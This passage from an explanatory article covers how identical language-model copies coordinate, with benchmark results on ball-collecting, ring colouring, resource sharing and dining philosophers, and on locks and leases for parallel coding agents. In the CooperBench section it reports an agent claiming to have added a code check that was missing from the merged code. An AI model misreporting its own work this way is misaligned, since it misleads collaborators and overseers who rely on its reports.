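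The researchers compared seven prompts. *ReAct* instructs the model to reason about what it sees and take the most useful action. The *focal point* prompt comes from Aharon and colleagues, and the *no arbitrary conventions* prompt is Hayler and colleagues' rule. Three prompts use *theory of mind*, meaning the model predicts what the other agent will do and responds to it. In the basic version the model only predicts actions, in ProAgent it also infers intentions, and in HypMinds it tests hypotheses about the other agent's strategy.

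| Prompt | Light balls | Heavy balls | Four of each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Focal point | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| No arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
| Theory of mind, basic | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of mind, ProAgent | 68.7% | 72.0% | 34.7% | 58.4% |
| Theory of mind, HypMinds | 66.0% | 62.0% | 47.3% | 58.4% |
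| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

With ReAct, the copies almost always lifted the heavy balls but usually failed with the light ones. One copy alone would collect eight light balls in eight steps, so a pair that fails to collect them in ten does worse than one copy.

Fair private coins would solve the light-ball task almost as well as the best prompt. If each copy picked evenly among the remaining balls, the pair would need on average

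$$
\frac87 + \frac65 + \frac43 + 2 \approx 5.7 \text{ steps},
$$

and it would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time. (The earlier limit of 27% was for copies with only four rounds, which can't afford a single collision.) The light-ball task is hard for these copies because their choices are far from even. Random picking would fail badly with heavy balls, however, since two copies choosing evenly among eight balls pick the same one only an eighth of the time.

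### Why a name or a prediction is not enough

Labeling the copies Leader and Follower was not enough to make them act differently. At temperature 0, copies without further coordination instructions never finished the light-ball task on the table, with or without the labels. Being the Leader doesn't determine which ball to pick up, so both copies reached for the same one and changed their choice in the same way after each collision. A higher temperature made them act differently in some steps but made them worse at lifting heavy balls.

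As in a single choice, predicting the other copy goes wrong because both copies respond to the same prediction in the same way. With the basic theory-of-mind prompt and light balls, 34% of predictions were correct in the first step and 31% in later steps, when each copy could also see the other's past choices.

With heavy balls, about 92% of the predictions were correct, but the copies didn't need them, since they succeeded 97% of the time with ReAct, compared with 87% with theory of mind. When several balls seem equally obvious, the copies may guess differently about each other. Different guesses help with light balls, which may be why theory of mind beat ReAct there even though most predictions were wrong.

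### One division that both copies can work out

The Theory of Scene prompt asks each copy to work out how to divide the whole job and then take its own part. The copy first decides whether the agents share the same targets or already have separate parts. It then decides what each target requires and follows the matching rule:

- If a target needs every agent, all of them take the first such target in a standard order.
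- If a target needs exactly one agent, they divide such targets by role, using the same order.
- If the work has stages, each agent does the stage that belongs to its role.

In one episode, the list began with four heavy balls and ended with four light ones. Both copies started with red, the first heavy ball. Once the heavy balls were gone, the Leader took orange and the Follower took purple, the first two light balls on the list.

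This prompt raised average success to 99.6%, from 71.1% for the best of the other prompts. The next table shows that the copies needed both the prompt and the labels to collect light balls at temperature 0. (The first row covers only the table version of the task.)

| | Copies with the same description | Leader and Follower |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Theory of Scene prompt | 0.7% | 100% |

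With heavy balls, the prompt worked every time even without labels, since the copies only had to agree. Randomness could not replace the labels in the light-ball task, where copies with the same description still finished only 11% of the time at temperature 1. The names mattered less. Copies called A0 and A1 succeeded 93% of the time at temperature 0 and 99% at temperature 0.7.

The copies didn't need memory for this either. When the researchers hid each copy's past choices from the other, the success rate was 98.7% with light balls and 100% in the other two settings. A copy can work out its part from the balls still on the table, just as an oblivious robot works out its move from the current positions.

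### What the prompt supplies

The copies took this way of dividing the work from their prompt, which had instructions to use a "canonical order", to converge on the first joint target and to "take your share by role" of the rest. They also read in the task description that they "reason in exactly the same way" and that only their labels distinguished them. The experiment shows that copies can follow a written convention and adapt it to the situation, but not that they can find one unaided.

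The researchers added the same questions about roles and targets to the basic theory-of-mind prompt to separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of predicting. Success rose from 73% to 89% with light balls but fell from 87% to 69% with heavy balls. The copies still had to respond to their predictions, which could override the common order.

In DivvyBench, the question about what each target requires contributed most to success. Without it, success fell to 18% when the table held both kinds of ball. Dropping the question about whether the agents already had separate parts made almost no difference, because they never had them in this task.

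The prompt also doesn't specify which share of the balls the Leader should take, which could be the first half of the list or every other ball. The copies still wasted 15% of their steps in the light-ball task, partly because they sometimes divided the list differently. A developer could remove this ambiguity with a rule such as "the Leader takes the first ball on the list and the Follower takes the last".

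### More agents, other models and different lists

The researchers also tested groups of three, four and five copies. Because matching is harder in larger groups, success with heavy or mixed balls fell under every prompt except Theory of Scene, where it stayed near 100%.

The Theory of Scene prompt also averaged between 98% and 100% with three other open models, Gemma-4-26B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-9B, and pairs of different models averaged 98% or more with it. ReAct's success with light balls varied much more, from 41% to 93% across the four models, so a developer who relies on a model's habits may have to start again after changing models. None of these models is close to the strongest now available.

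The copies had all seen the balls in the same order until the researchers reversed the list for one of them. ReAct copies tend to take the first item, so their success rate rose from 41% to 95% with light balls and fell from 97% to zero with heavy balls. With the Theory of Scene prompt, success was 99% with light balls, 93% with heavy balls and 83% with both. In the table version, the copies often restored a common order by sorting the colours alphabetically.

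### Sharing a lake and a kitchen

*Theory of Scene* also reports results on two existing tests. In one, GovSim, five copies share a resource such as a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month every copy privately decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain. The copies can safely take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, so they all need to choose the same modest amount.

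Over 12 months, the resource lasted 85% of the time on average with the Theory of Scene prompt, 59% with the rule against arbitrary conventions and 32% with basic theory of mind. Copies that predicted heavy fishing by the others tried to take fish before them. In games ten times as long, the stock also collapsed in many runs with the Theory of Scene prompt, typically in a single round in which the copies divided all of it instead of the safe half. If all five copies take 20 tons by mistake, nothing is left, whereas if only one does and the others take 10, the lake recovers to 80 tons.

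With enough copies, this matching task becomes a splitting task. If there are 100 copies, each one's safe share is half a ton, but they can only catch whole tons, so half of them must take one ton and the other half nothing.

In Overcooked, a Chef and an Assistant prepare dishes in a kitchen where only one of them can use a station at a time. The Theory of Scene prompt produced 3.7 dishes per episode, compared with 3.1 for the best alternative. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers added Theory of Scene's two questions to the basic theory-of-mind prompt. The labels probably help more here because people already expect an assistant to chop the vegetables and a chef to cook them, whereas they have no such expectations about what a leader and a follower do with coloured balls.

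### Two colours on an odd ring

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed the copies in a ring of 3, 5 or 11 and left them to work out their own strategy. Each had to choose one of two colours, aiming to differ from both neighbours. In an odd ring, not every neighbouring pair can differ, so the best result leaves one pair with the same colour. If all the copies start white and switch to avoid matching their neighbours, they all become black, then white again.

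Each copy saw its own past colours and those of its neighbours. It could also write private notes and read them in the next round. The researchers ran each test five times for 15 steps. A score of 100% means the ring had the best possible colouring throughout, and 0% means it was no better than at the start.

| Method | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 73% | 58% | 70% |
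| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Random colours | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| Update with probability 0.3 | 75% | 80% | 83% |

GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini also failed to escape the loop, even though they could see it in their histories. The older reasoning model o3 did escape, but a simple program that updated its colour with probability 0.3 scored higher on every ring. o3's main advantage was that it rarely disturbed a good colouring. It avoided making the colouring worse in at least 98% of steps, compared with 89% to 93% for the program.

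Copies of o3 often escaped the loop by writing a note to wait before switching colours. This would fail if they all waited at the same time. In one run on a ring of five, three copies held their colours while the other two switched, which broke the loop. The copies' random draws probably led them to write different notes, so their reasoning acted as a private coin. When the researchers gave o3's final notes to copies of o3-mini, those copies escaped in two of three trials on the smallest ring.

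In a small follow-up on the ring of three, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all reached the best colouring. But the prompts gave every copy a number and listed its neighbours' numbers, so the copies were not anonymous. GPT-5.1 used these numbers in its notes, proposing that the copy with the smallest number switch while the others stay. If all three copies start white, this leaves one black and two white, which is the best colouring.

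GPT-5.1 thus came up with its own rule for using a bare label, which the Qwen copies in DivvyBench failed to do. GPT-5.6 Luna probably did the same with the labels Player 1 and Player 2 in the tests by Sinishaw and colleagues. The labels Leader and Follower may therefore have failed because of a weakness in smaller models rather than a general limit.

### Newer models at the dining table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested several more recent models on the dining philosophers, a classic computer science problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all grab the fork on their left, nobody can eat, which is called a *deadlock*.

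When all five copies acted at once, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13%, although the samples were too small to distinguish GPT-5.2 from random play. The philosophers had individual names, so labels alone were again not enough to prevent deadlock.

The researchers then varied the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

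| Instructions or information | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 90% | 0.15 |
| Standard prompt and a record of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| Predict what your neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Sometimes wait before you grab a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Take the right fork first if your number is even, the left if it is odd | 0% | 0.73 |

Letting the agents see the past made no detectable difference to deadlock. Having them wait at irregular times, which works like a private coin flip, prevented deadlock but wasted time. Giving each agent a numbered label and a rule for using it also prevented deadlock, and produced more than twice as many meals.

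Prediction worked much better here than in DivvyBench. The prompt gave copies part of a solution by advising them to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab a fork. The environment also helped, because if two copies reached for the same fork, the lower-numbered copy got it, whereas in DivvyBench neither copy gets a contested ball.

Later in the year, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested newer models but had the philosophers act one at a time in a shuffled order. Deadlock rates were 10% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for GPT-5.4. These figures don't show whether copies of a model can choose different actions when they act at the same time, because taking turns already puts them in different situations. A low deadlock rate also doesn't mean that the work gets done. Mistral-Small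 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes, but its philosophers never ate.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested a newer model with simultaneous choices. Eleven players, who could see the last three results, repeatedly chose one of two sides. Each player on the less popular side gained a point, and each of the others lost one. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.40 points each per round on average, compared with 0.26 for copies of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Players tossing fair coins would lose about 0.25, so the stronger model's copies did worse than chance. This result comes from only two runs, with the model set to low reasoning effort.

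In games that mixed the two models, the researchers also gave every player a private random number between 0 and 1, which it could use or ignore. The obvious use is to choose one side if the number is below 0.5 and the other if it is above. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices matched such a rule only 58% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

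## Where does the look-compute-move cycle fail for language-model agents?

In most of the tests of repeated choice, the researchers' software collected the copies' choices and carried them all out together. Agents that share a code repository or a group of servers have no software that does this. Each agent reads, thinks and acts at its own pace, so the others can change the repository or servers before it acts on what it read.

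### A cycle that takes minutes

| Phase | Semi-synchronous robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Look | Sees all the robots at one instant | Reads a prompt, then opens files or runs searches one after another |
| Compute | Takes no time | Generates text for seconds, minutes or hours |
| Move | Finishes one move before anyone looks again | Makes a series of tool calls, which may fail partway and which other agents may see half done |

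The asynchronous model, in which each phase takes an unpredictable time, describes these agents much better than the semi-synchronous one. An agent's snapshot can also stay stale for longer than a robot's, because a robot takes a new snapshot in every cycle, while a file that an agent has read stays in its prompt. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent keeps treating the old contents as true until it reads the file again or is notified of the change.

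In one recorded example, two agents worked on a live cluster of servers. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty software version. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one service, called geo, using whatever version geo was running.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services and finds three with the faulty version, including geo |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's version, which is still the faulty one |
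| 6.1 s | B creates the trial copy with the faulty version |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services on its list |

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version and was due to receive real traffic at the next release. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had finished first, A would have found the trial copy and repaired it too.

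The agents had different tasks and never wrote to the same service. The error came from what they had read, so role labels or separate sets of files would not have prevented it.

### The coin rule when moves are late

Atomic cycles guarantee that a robot's partner is still where the robot saw it, unless the partner moves in the same round. The coin rule (go to the partner on heads, stay on tails) relies on this guarantee to give the robots an even chance of meeting in every round.

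Suppose the scheduler can instead delay a robot after its toss and can see the results of past tosses. Robot A stands at 0 and robot B at 8.

1. The scheduler activates A until it tosses heads. A plans to walk to 8, and the scheduler holds it at 0.
2. The scheduler activates B until it also tosses heads. B sees A at 0 and plans to walk there.
3. The scheduler releases both robots, and they swap places.

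The robots are again 8 apart with no unfinished plans, so the scheduler can repeat this forever. The schedule is fair because a robot that keeps tossing eventually gets heads with probability 1.

The robots still end up apart if B walks before A. B reaches A at 0, but A then leaves for 8, which is now empty. The movement rules in Défago and colleagues' model checker give the same result. When one robot completes a move to the other, the rules turn the second robot's unfinished move into a "miss", which leaves the robots apart.

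The scheduler needs to see the tosses for this to work. Suppose it decides in advance to hold A after one toss while B completes $n$ cycles. B ends up at A's position unless all its tosses are tails, so

$$
P(\text{meet}) = \tfrac12\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right) + \tfrac12 \cdot 2^{-n} = \tfrac12 .
$$

The first term covers the case where A tossed tails and B came to A, and the second covers the case where A tossed heads and B never left. The chance of meeting is the same as with atomic cycles, however long the delay.

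Real agents' delays can depend on what they choose, even though no malicious scheduler sets them. An agent may take a second to decide to wait but minutes to do anything else. Suppose a robot needs ten seconds to set off after tossing heads, but can toss again one second after tossing tails. Its partner has time for ten more tosses before the robot leaves, and the chance that all ten are tails is only 1 in 1,024.

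### How an unfinished move preserves the past

In Défago and colleagues' triangle example, two memoryless robots keep circling because one of them always has an outdated destination. The same can happen with Midpoint, though the triangle shrinks.

They also give a version with colours. The colours 1, 2 and 3 form a circle, and a robot changes to the next colour only when its partner already shows it. If both robots start idle, there is at most one change, because the colours then match. But suppose A starts at 1, while B starts at 2 and has already decided to change to 3. A looks and decides to change to 2. B changes to 3, looks, sees that A still shows 1, and decides to change to 1. A then changes to 2, sees that B shows 3, and decides to change to 3. The colours go round forever because B started the run with a change pending.

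Under a semi-synchronous scheduler, old plans can't survive like this because every active robot finishes its plan within the round.

Agents can bring back old information in a similar way. Suppose agent A reads a settings file, agent B deletes a faulty line from it, and A then edits its older copy and saves that over the whole file. The faulty line returns, although neither agent kept a note of it between tasks.

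### Which part of the cycle has to be indivisible?

Okumura and colleagues study two schedulers that lie between semi-synchrony and full asynchrony. Under a *look-compute atomic* scheduler, once a robot has looked, no other robot can look until the first finishes computing. Under a *move-atomic* scheduler, no robot can look while another is moving.

Viglietta's two-colour rules passed the model checker's test under the look-compute atomic scheduler but not under the move-atomic one. In the run where they fail under full asynchrony, no robot looks while its partner is moving, so making moves indivisible doesn't prevent the failure. Making looking and computing a single indivisible step does prevent it, because a robot's new colour is already visible when its partner next looks, however long the robot then takes to move.

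Agents should therefore announce a choice as soon as they make it and do the slow work afterwards. If an agent reads a task list, thinks for an hour and only then records its choice, others may choose the same task during that hour, even if each tool call is indivisible.

The coin rule fails under both schedulers because a robot without a light shows no sign of its decision, and the scheduler can still delay the robot between deciding and moving.

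### Where even the asynchronous model falls short

A robot's snapshot captures a single moment, but an agent reads files at different times, so what it has read may never have all been true at once. An agent may also be unable to see another agent's work if each works in a private copy of the code. The software around the agents can't easily track what they have read. Lyu and colleagues report that S-Bus, a system that reconstructs agents' reads from web traffic, could not detect 74% of the reads in one coding test.

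A robot can walk back from the wrong place, but a language-model agent can't unsend an email or a payment. Lyu and colleagues' system requires most tools to come with a way to undo their effects. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves a copy. If an action can't be undone, the agent must wait until every agent ahead of it in a fixed order has finished.

The robot model also assumes a fixed number of robots and a fair scheduler that activates each of them infinitely often. But language-model agents can stop permanently mid-task, and new ones can start at any time. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a Claude instance that accidentally killed its own process and ended the loop that restarted it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams as experimental and lists known limitations in resuming sessions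 and coordinating tasks.

Agents do have one advantage over the robots, since they can look again partway through a move. An agent that rereads a file just before saving it is much less likely to overwrite someone else's change. It can still overwrite a change that another agent saves between the second reading and the write, unless the storage system checks for this.

### Two copies and eight tasks

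Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, read the same list of eight open tasks, B 5 seconds after A. Each thinks for 90 seconds and chooses the first task. The result depends on how they record their claims to it.

| Method | A at 90 s | B at 95 s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last write wins | Writes "task 1: A" | Replaces it with "task 1: B" | Both do task 1, and the list shows only B |
| Lock file | Creates a file called task-1.lock | Can't create the file because it exists | A does task 1, and B must choose again |
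| Conditional write | Writes its claim "if the list is still version 7", which makes it version 8 | Sends the same condition, and the storage system rejects it | A does task 1, and B must choose again |

Last-write-wins storage can cause duplicate work even if copies A and B choose different tasks. If each saves the whole list, B's later version erases A's claim, and a third copy may then take A's task.

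A lock file works only if the storage system checks for the file and creates it in one step. If a copy first checks that no lock exists and then creates one, another copy can do the same in between.

A conditional write detects that the list has changed, but it may also reject harmless claims. If the whole list has one version number, B's claim fails even when A has taken a different task. Giving each task its own version number avoids this.

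A lock file or a conditional write lets completely identical copies act differently. The storage system has to process one request before the other, so one copy receives "accepted" and the other "rejected", and these different inputs serve as a kind of role label. But in DivvyBench, two copies that reached for the same light ball both failed, so the collision didn't distinguish them.

However, the copies now communicate, because their shared list of claims works like a full light. B learns even from a bare "rejected" that another agent made the claim first.

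Locking the task list while a copy thinks can reduce the total amount of thinking without changing how long the copies take to claim their tasks. Suppose eight copies start together, think for 90 seconds before each attempt to claim a task, and always choose the first open one. One copy succeeds every 90 seconds, so the last one succeeds after 12 minutes, by which time the copies have thought $8 + 7 + \cdots + 1 = 36$ times. If each copy instead locks the whole list while it thinks, the last one still succeeds after 12 minutes, but the copies think only eight times in total and spend the rest of the time waiting.

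Random choice speeds this up. If the eight copies chose evenly and independently, and each task had its own version number, they would claim

$$
8\left(1 - \left(\tfrac78\right)^8\right) \approx 5.3
$$

tasks on average at the first attempt. It is faster still to claim a task before thinking about it, since a rejected copy then loses only a moment and can try the next task.

### What happens when coding agents work in parallel

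Many developers build agents with general frameworks that don't resolve such conflicts. According to *S-Bus* (2026), LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI don't let an agent take ownership of shared data that other agents could change. Conflicts are detected only afterwards, if at all.

Carlini used lock files in early 2026, when he had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. Each instance started in a fresh container with no memory of earlier sessions, so notes on progress and failed attempts had to be kept in the project's files. An instance claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two claimed the same task, the version control system Git forced the second to choose another.

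Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the instances wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, for just under $20,000. They often made conflicting edits but could usually merge them.

The locks worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. But compiling the kernel was one large task, and every instance ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen instances were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an existing compiler, compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler compile the rest. The random selection gave identical agents different inputs, as a private coin would, so they ran into different bugs in different files.

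In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured what teams lose when agents choose their own tasks. Teams of up to five copies of one model worked on 20 small programming tasks. In some teams the researchers assigned the tasks beforehand, and in others the agents claimed tasks themselves and could message each other.

| Median result | Tasks assigned | Agents choose |
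|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra time of the slowest agent in a round | 2.6 s | 1.4 s |

The agents that chose for themselves edited the same files at the same time, rewrote each other's finished work and started tasks that depended on code not yet written. As a result, a typical team was slower than a single agent. Their one advantage was that faster agents could take over work from slower ones.

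Agents can still fail to coordinate when they can exchange messages. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program. The agents worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, pairs succeeded on about 25% of the 652 tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

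The messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 51% for the others. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't work together. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use.

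Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if it didn't exist. In another 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. One agent said it had added a check at particular lines, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't have noticed before the merge because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. Robots with lights don't have this problem, because each robot sees the colour its partner actually shows. An agent's message can be wrong, so a shared record that the storage system updates is more reliable.

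### Locks, leases, delays and dispatchers

Developers have several ways to keep parallel agents apart.

| Method | What separates the copies | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | The storage system grants it to one copy | Other copies wait | The holder stops working, or two agents wait for each other forever |
| Conditional write | The storage system accepts one copy's write | Rejected work | Busy agents keep having to start again |
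| Lease (a lock that expires) | The storage system grants it to one copy | Renewals, and waiting after a crash | It expires while its holder is still working |
| Random delay | A private coin | Waiting, even when no other agent is active | Two delays are too close together |
| Central dispatcher | The dispatcher assigns different tasks | An extra agent or program, which can become a bottleneck | The dispatcher stops or divides the work badly |

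Locks suit short operations, such as adding a name to a list. Cursor, which makes a code editor, let agents of equal status coordinate through a shared file protected by a lock. Some agents held the lock too long, didn't release it or failed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three would have without the delays. In a follow-up, Cursor reported that more prompting didn't help. Replacing locks with a check for conflicts reduced the waiting but didn't end the agents' confusion. Developers can avoid some of these mistakes by having ordinary software take and release the locks.

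Lyu and colleagues compared such methods on ten pairs of tasks they had designed to conflict. With locks, an agent locked everything it read or changed and kept the locks until it finished. With conflict checks, an agent worked freely but had to start again if another agent had changed something it had read. The third method only notified an agent of a relevant change, and the agent decided what to repair. The table compares each method with running the two agents one after the other.

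| Method | Speed | Text processed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | Only 13% of runs ended correctly |
| Locks | 1.04 times | More | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Conflict checks and restarts | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per run |
| Notification | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | The agent misjudged the change in 5% of runs |

Deadlocks were common because agents read so much before they start. If both have read the same record, each holds a lock that stops the other from changing it. With restarts, an agent lost minutes of work over a change that might not matter. In the example with the trial copy, agent B needed only one command to correct the version after it was notified. The pair finished in 33 seconds, compared with 53 with locks and 64 with restarts. Locks and restarts should waste less time in ordinary work, where agents clash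 less often.

Notification also needs something to break the tie between the agents. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both start at 8, and one agent must set $x$ to half of $y$ while the other must set $y$ to half of $x$. If they act together, both numbers become 4. Each agent then learns that the number it used has changed and corrects its result, so both become 2, then 1, and so on forever. Lyu and colleagues prevent this by ranking the agents at the start, which serves the same purpose as the labels Leader and Follower, and sending notices only from higher-priority agents to lower-priority ones. If the first agent ranks higher, it sets $x$ to 4 and stops, and the second corrects $y$ to 2 and stops.

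A lease lets another agent take over a task when the first stops midway, but the right length is hard to choose. A 60-second lease expires before an agent can finish 90 seconds of thinking, unless the agent or its software keeps renewing it. A one-hour lease can leave a stopped agent's task untouched for an hour. If a lease expires too early, a second agent takes the task, and the first may later overwrite the second's work. The storage system can prevent the overwrite by numbering the leases and rejecting any write that carries an old number.

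Random delays need no shared record of claims beyond the task list itself, but they work only if the gap between reading and claiming is short. Suppose two agents each wait a random time of up to $W$ seconds and then need $g$ seconds to read the list and record a claim. The second misses the first one's claim with probability

$$
1 - \left(1 - \frac{g}{W}\right)^2 .
$$

Suppose two agents each wait a random time of up to ten minutes, read the task list, and think for 90 seconds before claiming a task. The chance that the second agent reads the list before the first has claimed a task is about 28%. If the agents claim a task within one second of reading the list, the chance falls to 0.3%. The surrounding software should choose the delays, because copies of a model asked for a random number often give the same one.

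A central dispatcher removes the need for copies to choose different tasks, but it also needs information about which tasks affect each other. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) tested LATTE, a system in which five agents share a record of the tasks, their owners and their required order. A lead agent assigns work, idle agents can also claim it, and one program settles competing claims. The table gives averages per trial for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on data analysis, debugging and programming tasks.

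| | LATTE | Leader assigns tasks | No leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents write to the same function at once | 1.0 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| An agent overwrites earlier work | 4.3 | 22.8 | 35.4 |
| Characters written but discarded | 5,236 | 45,436 | 78,062 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 74% |

A leader was therefore not enough to stop agents from overwriting each other. A fixed plan wasn't enough either, as accuracy fell to 58% when the lead agent made a task graph at the start and nobody could change it. The fixed plan matched LATTE's accuracy on the programming task, where the agents knew all the required functions in advance, but did worse on data analysis and debugging.

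LATTE also handles stalled agents with a mechanism similar to a lease. If an agent is inactive for too long, the system alerts the lead agent, which can make the task available again. It did so in 36% of trials. At the 95th percentile, a task took 130 seconds, compared with 294 seconds under the fixed plan.
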